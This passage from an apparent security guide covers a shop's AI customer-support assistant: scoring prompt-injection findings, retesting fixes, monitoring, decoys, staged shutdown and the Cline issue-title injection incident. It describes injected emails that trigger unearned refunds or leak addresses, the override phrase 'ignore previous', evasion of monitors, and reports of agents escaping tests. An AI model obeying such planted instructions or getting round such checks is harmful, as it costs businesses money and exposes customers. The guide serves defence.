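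Neither score reflects what an attempt costs the attacker. At a 2% success rate, he needs fifty attempts on average to succeed once. Fifty emails cost almost nothing, so the low success rate hardly deters him. If the attack needed a gift message instead, each attempt would require an order, and fifty $38 kettles cost $1,900. The auditors should therefore report the success rate and the cost per attempt next to the score.

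CVSS also excludes the amount of money lost and the number of customers affected, which FIRST leaves each organisation to judge. In the gift-message attack, one leaked address could count as a low loss of confidentiality because it is so little data, or as a high one because the consequences are serious. CVSS has a separate value for danger to people, but FIRST defines it for attacks that alter data or interrupt a service and could predictably injure someone. It therefore doesn't cover an attack that only reveals an address to a stalker. The shop should rank this finding above the refund email whatever their scores.

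People often score the same flaw differently. At the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, the person who reported a flaw, the project's team and the foundation's security team often each score it, then agree on a result. The shop could do the same with its auditors, especially if a rating looks inflated. Tagwercher's sample rates a leaked system prompt and the rule-breaking that followed it at 9.1, or critical, although it describes the leak as "not, on its own, an exploit".

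The bug-bounty company Intigriti thinks that CVSS still suits many security findings in AI products, but that safety findings need treatment specific to each customer. CVSS rates effects on data and availability, so there is no obvious way to use it to score an assistant that insults people.

### A score from OWASP's system for agents

OWASP has built a scoring system for agents on top of CVSS, called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It is easy to confuse with AISVS, the list of requirements. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and was still current in mid-2026, according to the security vendor Spektion. The formula is

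$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

$B$ is the CVSS 4.0 base score. $F$ is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

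The support assistant scores 1 for autonomy, because it pays refunds without a person, and 1 for language, because the text of an email drives its tool calls. The auditors give it 0.5 each for tools, use of context, variable behaviour and opacity. It scores 0 for long-term memory, changing identities, work with other agents and self-modification. That makes $F = 4$, and with no mitigation that checks whether a refund is due,

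$$(5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.97) \times 1 = 7.1$$

The refund email now rates as high, which can change how soon the shop has to act. Tagwercher's sample recommends fixing high findings within 30 days and medium ones within 90. The shop's agreement with its auditors includes one retest within 60 days, so a developer who used the whole 90 days would miss the retest.

But the score of 7.1 depends on small judgements. If the auditors had scored the use of context as 0, the result would have been 6.9, or medium. If they had counted the $100 limit and the daily cap as partial mitigation, it would have been 5.9. OWASP warns against comparing decimals within a band but treats a difference that crosses a boundary as meaningful.

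AIVSS doesn't solve the one-in-fifty problem either, because its formula has no input for how often an attack works, even though OWASP writes that the randomness of agents requires assessors to think about probability. If the ten factors describe the assistant as a whole, they are the same for every finding. With equal $T$ and $M$, the formula raises all the scores without changing their order. OWASP's examples avoid this by scoring the factors separately for each attack, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

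The shop has only one agent, so it can use CVSS with the success rate and a plain description of the harm. AIVSS would be more useful to a company deciding which of its thirty agents to examine first. Both can use OWASP's advice to reduce an agent's powers when those powers account for most of a score, because patching the underlying flaw will then achieve little. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1 under AIVSS.

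### Fixes that remove the harm

A developer can respond to the refund finding in an afternoon by adding a system prompt instruction to ignore delivery dates in emails, or a filter rule that blocks the phrase the auditors used. Either works against that email, but an attacker can get round it by rewording the email. David C gave the same warning about blocked phrases in general.

| Finding | Blocks one wording | Removes the harm |
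|---|---|---|
| An email triggers an unearned refund | A new line in the system prompt | The refund service checks the order record |
| A gift message makes a reply leak an address | A filter rule for the message | The order lookup leaves out gift messages |
| A link in a reply forwards the customer to an attacker's server | A filter rule for the attacker's address | The shop deletes the page that forwards visitors |

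A developer can tell which kind of fix she has by asking whether the harm could still happen if an attacker dictated all of the model's output. For example, in Tagwercher's sample, an assistant was supposed to ask the user before sending an email, but only the page in the user's browser enforced this, so a manipulated assistant could send email without asking. The report recommends making the server require the confirmation. For the leaked system prompt, it recommends moving the refusal rules to the server. It also recommends flagging messages that contain phrases such as "ignore previous", which might at least help staff notice clumsy attackers.

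If the lasting fix will take two weeks, a filter rule is still worth adding on the first day. The shop should keep the finding open until the lasting fix is in place, or it will be tempted to stop at the filter. Where no permission or cap can remove the harm, as with a cruel reply, the shop should record how much the fix lowers the rate of harm instead of marking the finding as fixed.

### The retest

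If auditors retest with only the original email, they can't tell whether a filter rule or a check against the order record is the better fix. Even for that test, they need to send the email many times, because an attack that works 2% of the time can easily fail 50 times in a row.

The auditors therefore also write 200 new versions of the email, which the developers don't see beforehand. Some are in other languages or attach a fake delivery note, and others give a different reason for the refund. They also send 20 refund requests that break the rule straight to the refund service. The results might look like this:

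| Version of the assistant | Original email, 200 runs | New wordings, 200 emails | Direct requests, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 4 requested, 4 paid | 5 requested, 5 paid | 20 paid |
| Filter rule | 0 requested | 4 requested, 4 paid | 20 paid |
| Order record check | 3 requested, 0 paid | 6 requested, 0 paid | 0 paid |

The filter rule fails against the new wordings. With the order record check, the model is as easy to manipulate as before, but the shop loses nothing. Someone who tested only the original email and counted the model's requests would have wrongly chosen the filter rule.

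The auditors also test how the check could fail. The refund service should refuse the refund and pass the request to a person if the order has no delivery date or the order database is down. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked last week should still get her $38, since a service that refuses everyone would pass every attack test.

The shop can now rate the finding again. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which maintains the standard, recommends validating a control before lowering a score because of it, and the retest did this. An email can no longer produce a refund that breaks the rule, so the loss of integrity becomes "none" and the CVSS score falls from 5.3 to 0.

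The AIVSS score falls only from 7.1 to 4.8 if the auditors keep the same base score and count the check as strong mitigation, because $M$ can't go below 0.67. OWASP calls this floor provisional, and argues that no mitigation can remove all the risk that an agent adds. That argument makes sense for a filter, but not for a fixed rule that refuses every such refund. Even with a base score of 0 and no credit for mitigation, the formula gives 3.9. The shop should close the finding based on the retest and ignore the remaining 4.8.

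### Tests that run at every change

A later change can undo the fix, for example if a developer rewrites the refund service and forgets the order record. The shop can prevent this by keeping the auditors' attacks as *regression tests*, which check that old flaws haven't returned.

The 20 direct requests don't involve the model, so they take seconds and give the same result every time. They should run whenever anyone changes the code, and the shop should block the release if even one results in a payment. Running the 400 emails costs money and takes longer. The shop can run them after any change that would call for a new audit, and after edits to the system prompt or filter. This roughly matches OWASP's advice to reassess an agent after material changes to its design, when new attacks appear, and on a regular schedule.

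For the emails, any payment should block the release too, but the model's requests need a looser limit. At a true rate of 2%, 200 runs of the original email will usually produce between one and eight requests, and will produce ten or more less than 1% of the time. Blocking the release at ten or more requests would therefore catch a deterioration without raising many false alarms. Allowing no requests at all would block nearly every release, and the developers would soon ignore the limit.

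The test set also becomes less useful over time, because developers adjust the prompt until it passes and attackers change their methods. Someone outside the team should add new wordings every few months and keep some of them hidden from the developers. The test emails are working attacks, so the shop should store them as carefully as its keys.

### Accepting what remains

A customer who lies convincingly can still get a refund under the rule, because the order record can't show whether a kettle bought last week has a cracked lid. The shop could have a person check every photo, but may reasonably decide that this would cost more than the false refunds.

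OWASP wants someone at the appropriate level of an organisation to accept such risks explicitly, and describes a governance board and a separate classification committee. A shop with one AI assistant needs only a named person who answers for the loss and has the authority to prevent it. For refunds, that could be the customer service manager. The developer who would otherwise have to fix the problem shouldn't decide. A director should decide on risks to customers' addresses, with advice from whoever handles data protection, because customers would bear the harm and have no say in the decision.

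The manager's written acceptance should state the most the shop can lose, which here is one refund per customer per year and $2,000 a day in total. It should also have an end date, and a sensible limit is six months for a risk of this size or a few weeks for a serious flaw that is waiting for a fix. The acceptance should end early if the shop raises the cap, changes the model or sees a jump in refunds. When it ends, the finding reopens unless the manager signs again.

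### Telling customers and suppliers

The auditors found the refund flaw on a test copy, so as far as the shop knows, nobody has lost anything yet. Before deciding whom to tell, the security lead should search the live refund records for payments that broke the rule. If someone has used the flaw, the shop has lost money but no customer data, and has no duty to tell its customers. If a similar search showed that the gift-message flaw had leaked a real address, the shop would probably have to tell the authority within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. It would also have to tell the affected person if the risk to her was high, as it would be if someone was stalking her.

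Suppliers are partly responsible for some findings. If the attachment reader crashes on a malformed file, every company that uses the library has the same problem, and the shop should tell the publisher privately. The refund finding arose because the shop failed to include a check and an email could manipulate the model. The model's maker may want to see that email, so the shop should send it along with its success rate, using invented customer data in place of real data. The shop should build its own fix without waiting for a reply.

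A reported finding may wait a long time for a fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many leading developers before release. He says the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. He names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

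Model makers are also developing severity scales. Anthropic has published an early draft of one for jailbreaks. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The refund email would probably rate very low on such a scale, if it counted as a jailbreak at all, because the model's maker allows paying refunds. A finding that costs the shop $2,000 a day may therefore never become a top priority for its supplier.

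## Monitoring the live application and responding to incidents

The shop's regression tests check only for attacks that somebody has already thought of. To catch others once the support assistant is live, staff need to be able to see what it is doing and stop it while they investigate.

### What to record

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger knows what she ordered. The security lead has to work out which email caused the leak and what was in the assistant's context at the time. For each email, the shop should record:

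- the model version that answered, and the versions of the system prompt and filter
- the help articles that retrieval added
- every tool call with its inputs and result, including calls that a tool refused
- the key and customer number behind each call, and the person or rule that approved any refund
- the filter's verdict, the final reply and the cost.

The shop's own code should write these records, because a manipulated model could leave things out. The assistant's account should have no access to them. An injection in a recorded email could also manipulate any model that staff use to summarise the records.

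The records are also a second copy of customers' private data, which may include an illness mentioned to explain a late return. Microsoft lists logs among the places from which an agent's confidential data can leak. The GDPR requires the shop to delete personal data it no longer needs. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for 90 days, readable by only two people, and to keep the versions, order numbers, amounts and costs for a year. After 90 days, an investigator could still see that the assistant paid a refund, but could no longer read the email that led to it.

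### Signals and false alarms

The assistant's actions are often a better sign of an attack than the wording of an email. For example, the order lookup might refuse several requests for other people's orders, the email tool might remove an outside link from a reply, or someone might use one of the assistant's keys from an unfamiliar computer. Most of these signals can have innocent causes, such as a mistyped order number.

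A decoy gives fewer false alarms. The shop can add an order from an invented customer to the live database. No genuine email should trigger a lookup of that order, so staff should investigate any lookup immediately.

According to a draft design pattern from Open Security Architecture, a sudden drop in alerts can also be a warning, because it may mean that attackers are evading the monitor or that its data feed has failed. The shop can send itself a harmless test attack every morning and check that the alert arrives.

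As with the filter, catching more attacks usually means more false alarms. Suppose 40 of the month's 40,000 emails are attacks, and staff spend five minutes on each alert. The shop could choose between these settings:

| When the monitor raises an alert | Attacks caught | False alarms | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suspicious wording (95% of attacks, 2% of ordinary emails) | 38 | 799 | 70 hours |
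| Very suspicious wording (60% of attacks, 0.1% of ordinary emails) | 24 | 40 | 5 hours |
| Slightly suspicious wording and a refused tool call | 23 | 4 | 2 hours |

Each month, the first setting catches 14 more attacks than the second and takes about 64 more hours. If 2% of those 14 attacks would have succeeded, at $100 each, the extra work saves $28 a month. The extra work isn't worth it for refunds, but it might be for protecting customers' addresses. If 3% of emails lead to a reply that contains an address, the shop can use the first setting for those alone and get about 24 false alarms a month.

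The third setting assumes that 60% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary emails lead to a refused tool call, whatever their wording. That assumption is probably optimistic, since an angry customer who demands $150 could trigger both conditions. The setting also misses any attack that stays within the limits, because it doesn't lead to a refused tool call.

The shop therefore has to check the refunds it has paid as well. It pays about 40 a day, and if they are independent, the total would reach 60 by chance only about once in 18 months. An alarm at 60 would catch a sudden rush but miss an attacker who takes ten fraudulent refunds a day. If someone also reviews 20 randomly chosen refunds a week, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one of the attacker's, though the reviewer may not recognise it as fraudulent.

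### The Cline incident

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes what happened:

1. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. An attacker could therefore run his own code by putting a prompt injection in a report's title.
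2. The job couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache, a temporary store of files, with the job that published new versions every night. An attacker could flood the cache until GitHub deleted the real files, then plant altered ones. When the nightly job loaded them, his code could reach the secret tokens that Cline used to publish its software.
3. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1. Cline did nothing about it until he made it public on February 9, then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens.
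4. One of the tokens was for npm, a public library from which programmers install software. Cline deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked.
5. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, another open-source program, on the user's computer. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and cancelled the token.

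Developers downloaded the compromised Cline CLI 2.3.0 roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

Cline doesn't explain how it learned of the bad version. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* credits StepSecurity's automated monitoring, but gives two incompatible times for the alert: 14 minutes and eight hours after publication. If the first is right, the monitoring worked well and most of the delay came after the alert.

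To check for other problems, Cline reviewed every version it had published since December 21. A company that deleted its records after 30 days couldn't have looked back that far. Cline also removed the AI jobs, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job and version of the source code. When it replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one has stopped working.

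### What researchers showed and what attackers did

Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker could get from a bug report to Cline's published software. The attacker is known only to have used an exposed token to publish a version. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to the flaw that Khan found, the most likely explanation. If so, the injection happened before Cline removed the job on February 9, and the attacker benefited from the mistake with the token eight days later. His motive is unclear, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and he changed nothing else.

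There is otherwise little public evidence of criminals using indirect injection. The attacks on the Comet browser came from its auditors and a competitor, and those in the 2026 competition came from its entrants. News coverage can also make real attacks look more common than they are. For example, the AI Incident Database has five reports on the Cline case, which was a single incident.

Still, the Cline case makes it unwise to assume that only researchers use these attacks. The shop's own records may be its best evidence of how often people try them on its assistant.

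### Stopping the assistant in stages

An investigation can take days, so staff need ways to limit the damage before they know the cause. The shop can prepare four:

1. **Turn off one tool.** If refunds look wrong, the refund service stops accepting the assistant's requests and staff take over refunds. The assistant still answers questions.
2. **Make the assistant read-only.** It can look up orders and draft replies, but a person checks and sends them. This suits a suspected leak of addresses.
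3. **Withdraw its credentials.** Staff cancel its keys to the order database, refund service and email service. This also stops a thief who is using a copied key without going through the assistant.
4. **Shut it down.** All email goes to staff, about 1,300 messages a day. At five minutes each, that is 111 hours of work a day, so most customers would have to wait.

Staff don't have to go through these in order. If someone has stolen a key, they should cancel it immediately.

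Like the refund limits, the switches must be in conventional software. They must also hold back refunds and replies already waiting to go out. Staff should save the records before changing anything, and test each cancelled key afterwards to make sure it no longer works. An opinion article in SC Media also recommends reviewing the agent's recent actions, since an agent can do a lot quickly without exceeding its permissions.

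Anyone on duty in customer service should be allowed to turn off refunds without asking, because a mistaken stop only delays some payments. The security lead or a deputy can cancel keys or shut the assistant down. Restarting it is riskier, so a director should hear what went wrong before deciding whether to do it. Everyone may be asleep at 3:26 a.m., so software should automatically make the assistant read-only if the assistant looks up the decoy order. Speed matters more as attackers adopt AI. In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of such intrusions, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

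The shop also has to rehearse its response. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in which CISA and private companies worked through a simulated attack involving an AI system. The shop could run a smaller exercise twice a year, in which the security lead triggers the decoy alert without warning on a Friday evening and times the response. Staff then have to turn off refunds, replace a key, prove that the old one no longer works, and list every customer whose order the assistant read that day. They may discover that only one person can cancel keys, and that nobody can do it while that person is on holiday.

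### The ten practices from US agencies

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is what US agencies now call AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had escaped from tests that summer and broken into real organisations' systems.

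The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The support assistant's tasks are short, but it can still use most of them:

| Practice | What the shop can take from it |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Minimal permissions, a short list of allowed network connections and a fast way to stop the assistant. It has no model weights to protect and no group of agents that might coordinate. |
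| 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Severity levels, drills, outside auditors and an address for reports from outsiders, which someone reads every day |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Alerts on refused tool calls, the decoy order and unusual refund totals |
| 4. Validate and secure monitors | The daily test attack, and records that the assistant can't change |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | The records of each email, within the limits of privacy law |
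| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The four ways to stop the assistant |
| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A repeat of the successful attack, with new wordings, before the restart |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact details for suppliers and a draft message to customers |
| 9. Notify government | The data protection authority, if the GDPR requires it |
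| 10. Share information publicly | Optional, though a short account could help other shops |

The agencies also want executives to be more involved in pausing and restarting projects, according to Johnson. Their involvement makes sense for restarting the support assistant, but waiting for a director to approve a pause would give an attacker more time.

The document doesn't directly cover prompt injection, the shop's main threat. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so an injection isn't the primary cause of a control incident. If the assistant pays the same refund twice because a confirmation failed to arrive, that might count as a control incident, depending on how serious it is, but a refund paid because of a planted instruction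 would not. Staff often won't know which has happened when the first alert arrives, so they should use the same switches for both.

To respond to attacks, the shop can use NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists as future work updating that guide and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. Until NIST clarifies these responsibilities, the shop should set them out in its contract with the model company, including whom to call at night.

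The shop could also be the victim of somebody else's agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's practices leave victims dangerously exposed. NIST does tell companies to set up channels for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them, but all of this is voluntary.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The shop's developers can build these switches and records into their own code. A company with thirty agents on several vendors' platforms may have to repeat the work for each platform. The Agent Control Standard is meant to prevent this. It first appeared in May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* (2026). OWASP announced it as one of its projects in September, when it was at version 0.1.

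The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* has three layers. "Inspect" covers what an agent consists of, such as its models, tools and software versions, "Trace" covers what it did and why, and "Instrument" covers control while it runs. The standard defines how platforms provide *hooks*, through which a company can enforce its policies. For example, a platform could pause before each tool call and pass the call to a reference monitor that applies a rule such as "no refunds over $100". The company could then use the same rule on another platform that follows the standard.

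That leaves several things for the company to do or obtain elsewhere:

- It has to write the rules.
- Its platforms have to support the hooks, and a product that doesn't will stay outside the company's control.
- It still needs limits in the tools themselves. A thief who sends a stolen key straight to the refund service bypasses the agent's platform and every hook in it.
- It needs people to investigate the alerts and decide when to restart.

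The support assistant runs on the shop's own code, which already handles every tool call, so the shop gains little by adopting such an early version of the standard. It could ask for the standard when it next buys an agent from a vendor.

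## Keeping up when the guidance changes

The shop built its support assistant to specific editions of documents that their publishers keep revising. OWASP issued its current risk list on August 3, 2026, about 20 months after the previous one, which TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025) dates to November 17, 2024. OWASP had released a maturity framework for agentic AI in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and it added the Agent Control Standard in September. NIST renamed a project in October and published drafts in November and December.

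Most of these changes require no action from a shop that sells kettles, but someone has to look at each one to find out. With a fixed procedure, that can take ten minutes.

### From an announcement to a dated decision

1. One named person watches a short list of sources. At the shop this is the security lead, with a deputy for holidays. She follows OWASP's risk lists, AISVS, the data protection authority, the model company's release notes, the vulnerability alerts for the libraries in the component list, and NIST's bulletins. If a source produces nothing useful for a year, she drops it.
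2. She keeps a register of the versions in use. Each entry gives the publisher, title, version, status (draft or final) and release date, as TrustThink's public register does. She adds the places where the shop relies on the document, so that she knows which requirements, tests and contracts to open when a new version comes out.
3. She sorts each change into one of the four groups below. A new edition usually contains several kinds of change, so she sorts it entry by entry.
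4. For anything binding or newly risky, she names the control that already deals with it and looks for evidence that the control works. If she finds none, she records a gap and gives it an owner.
5. She writes down a decision with a date, a reason and a day to look again. She does this even when the decision is to change nothing, because a customer's auditor may ask about it a year later.

| Group | Question | Example | Deadline |
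|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Does a law or contract require it? | A corporate customer's contract demands AISVS v1.0 at level 2. | The date in the law or contract |
| New risk | Could this happen to the assistant? | OWASP describes a new way for output to do harm. | Comparison within two weeks |
| New wording | Is it the same demand under another name or number? | US agencies write "SI" for "AI". | The next time someone edits the shop's document |
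| No effect | Does it concern something the shop doesn't have? | OWASP adds a risk for companies that train models. | One line in the register |

She asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes. A change that looks like only a rewording can still be binding if a contract prescribes the words.

The register needs maintenance too. TrustThink's entry for the 2025 list has the right version and date, but its summary uses the name "model denial of service", which OWASP replaced in that edition.

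### Why a reference needs a version number

The auditor found a refund key that was 14 months old and recorded a failure against v1.0-C9.4.3, the requirement in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* to replace keys on a schedule. C9 is the standard's chapter on agents, and C9.4 is that chapter's section on agent identity.

If a later version adds a requirement at the start of that section, the rule about keys could become C9.4.4, and C9.4.3 would then be a different requirement. If the audit report said only "C9.4.3: failed", a developer who looked it up a year later would fix the wrong thing. OWASP recommends the version prefix because it treats an identifier without one as a reference to the latest text.

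A minor version of AISVS, such as v1.01, adds, removes or materially edits requirements. A major version, such as v2.0, changes chapters and sections. Work on v1.01 has begun. Small corrections don't get their own version number, so the shop should also keep a dated copy of the text its auditors used.

Contracts need the same care. If the shop promises a customer that it will meet "the current AISVS", it commits itself to requirements that nobody has written yet. It would do better to promise v1.0 at level 2 and allow itself six months to move to a later version.

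Citations of entries in OWASP's risk lists need the year, as in LLM06:2026, to be unambiguous. A link to the list can also be ambiguous. According to DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities*, OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, three months after the new edition came out.

### The OWASP list from 2025 to 2026

Suppose the shop had launched its assistant while the 2025 list was current. The new edition keeps all ten risks, renames one and moves eight. The security lead goes through them like this:

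| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Scope of the 2026 entry | Result for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Adds images, audio, video and lasting memory | New risk: test with photos |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Arranges countermeasures in tiers | No effect |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Refers to the agentic list where the model acts in its own right | New wording |
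| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Includes misplaced trust in model files | Check the embedding model's file, if the shop hosts it |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Absorbs tampering with fine-tuning | No effect, because the shop trains no model |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Shifts from blocked service to lopsided costs | New risk: limit the cost of each email |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Adds wrong answers that lead to wrong actions | Covered for refunds by the order record check |
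| Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | 8 | Adds tool descriptions, retrieved policies and other hidden text | New risk: search all of this text |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Unchanged | No effect |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Adds terminal codes and programs that load links automatically | New risk: check the log viewer |

Unbounded consumption rose furthest, by four places. Several commentators say excessive agency did, though it rose by only three. Invicti calls its rise the "biggest climb on the list", and whyaiman, in *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, calls it the biggest move just before noting that unbounded consumption climbed four places. The mistake is harmless, but it's a reason to take the ranks from the list rather than from articles about it.

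The ranks are of little use to the shop because they reflect a vote and incident records from many organisations. The assistant had the same three tools and $2,000 refund cap on August 4 as on August 2. Excessive agency rose in the ranking, but this gives the developers no new work because they have already limited what each tool can do. Improper output handling, which fell five places in the largest move in either direction, does expose a gap.

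The gap is in how staff read the records. Programmers often display logs in a terminal, a text window where they also type commands. Invisible character sequences called ANSI escape codes can make a terminal change colour, move the cursor or erase a line. An attacker could put such codes in an email or get the model to produce them. When the security lead displays the records, the codes might erase the line that shows a refused refund. It takes an hour or so to fix this by making the log viewer print the codes as ordinary visible characters.

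The changed guidance on unbounded consumption also matters to the shop. Invicti reports that OWASP no longer considers it enough to limit the number of requests, and now recommends limits that account for the tokens each request uses. Suppose an ordinary email costs the shop 2 cents to answer, and a short puzzle that makes the model reason at length costs $2. The shop accepts up to 20 emails a day from each sender and stops spending on the model at $60 a day. Two people who each send 20 puzzles would cost it $80, so they could shut the assistant down until the next day without exceeding the email limit. If the code stops work on any email at 10 cents and passes it to staff, the same 40 emails cost $4.

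Hidden context exposure covers more than the risk it replaced. A team that had checked only its system prompt under the 2025 list now has to check the tool descriptions and everything else the application adds to the context. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support chatbot whose prompt names an internal customer tier, GOLD_42A, and the agent that serves it. An attacker who extracts the prompt can pose as a customer in that tier. The severity of a leak depends on whether the text contains something an attacker can use, such as a key that could let him into another system, or only harmless instructions, such as one to be polite.

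According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover hidden context, keeping secrets out of it, and never using it as the only control on who may do what. The shop's developers once broke the last rule by putting the 30-day refund limit only in the system prompt. The security lead therefore searches the prompt and the tool descriptions for keys and staff names, and for any other rule that exists nowhere else.

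If the model receives customers' photos, the shop's 400 regression test emails don't cover prompt injection through images, because they contain only text. The team adds 20 photos of broken kettles with instructions written on the box or the label.

The whole review ends in a short record:

- August 28, 2026: the shop adopts the 2026 edition. The security lead signs the decision.
- The infrastructure lead changes the log viewer by September 4 and limits the cost of each email by September 18.
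- The security lead searches the hidden text by September 11, and the developers add the photo tests by September 25.
- Open findings get new labels with the year. Closed ones keep their old labels, also with the year.
- The security lead checks on October 1 that all of this has happened.

### NIST's new names and unfinished drafts

Official guidance can be harder to follow than OWASP's because documents change their names and spend years as drafts. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, making "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. The order also applies to websites and reports but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

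For the shop, this is a change of wording. The security lead should still set a date to revisit it, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If a later law attached duties to "SI", which products the law covers could depend on that definition. In the meantime, her search alerts need both "AI" and "SI", because some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

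NIST applied the order to current projects and left its older publications alone, so one project can now have a new name on its web page and an old one on its documents. In December 2026 its main documents on AI security stood as follows:

| Document | Latest step | What a company can use now |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays for AI systems | Renamed on October 20, 2026 | A concept paper and one outline |
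| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), now the Cyber SI Profile | Online working sessions in April and May 2026 | The preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | New draft on November 9, 2026 | The final edition of March 2025 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Draft of version 2.0 on December 9, 2026 | Version 1.0 |
| Incident response guide (SP 800-61) | Update named as future work on November 2, 2026 | The existing guide |

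NIST's control overlays would probably help the shop most. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for assistants built on LLMs and one for single agents. The support assistant fits both descriptions.

Neither overlay exists yet, even as a public draft. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline for predictive AI (models that forecast or classify) and asked for comments by February 13 to use in a first public draft. The project's page listed no such draft when NIST updated it in October. A company that had planned its security work around drafts in mid-2026 would still be waiting, and might not know the drafts were late unless someone checked.

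The Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft, which NIST shared to get comments on its direction before writing a first public draft. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing those comments.

An alert for one document number isn't enough, because NIST can change the number between versions. NIST first drafted its attack taxonomy in 2019 as IR 8269, then issued it as AI 100-2 in 2023 and 2025. The new draft is SP 2400-102, so an alert for "AI 100-2" could miss it. The end of a document number can help identify the version. The "e2025" in AI 100-2e2025 means the 2025 edition, and "ipd" on NIST's drafts means "initial public draft".

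### When to act on a draft

A draft can change a great deal or be abandoned. NIST took comments on *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) until January 2020 but never finished it. In March 2023 the agency replaced it with another draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). A company that had written the 2019 terms into its contracts would have relied on an unfinished text for more than three years and then had to rewrite the contracts.

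But an attack works just as well whether the document describing it is a draft or final. The shop can therefore use a draft for test ideas right away and wait to adopt its names and numbers until NIST has settled them.

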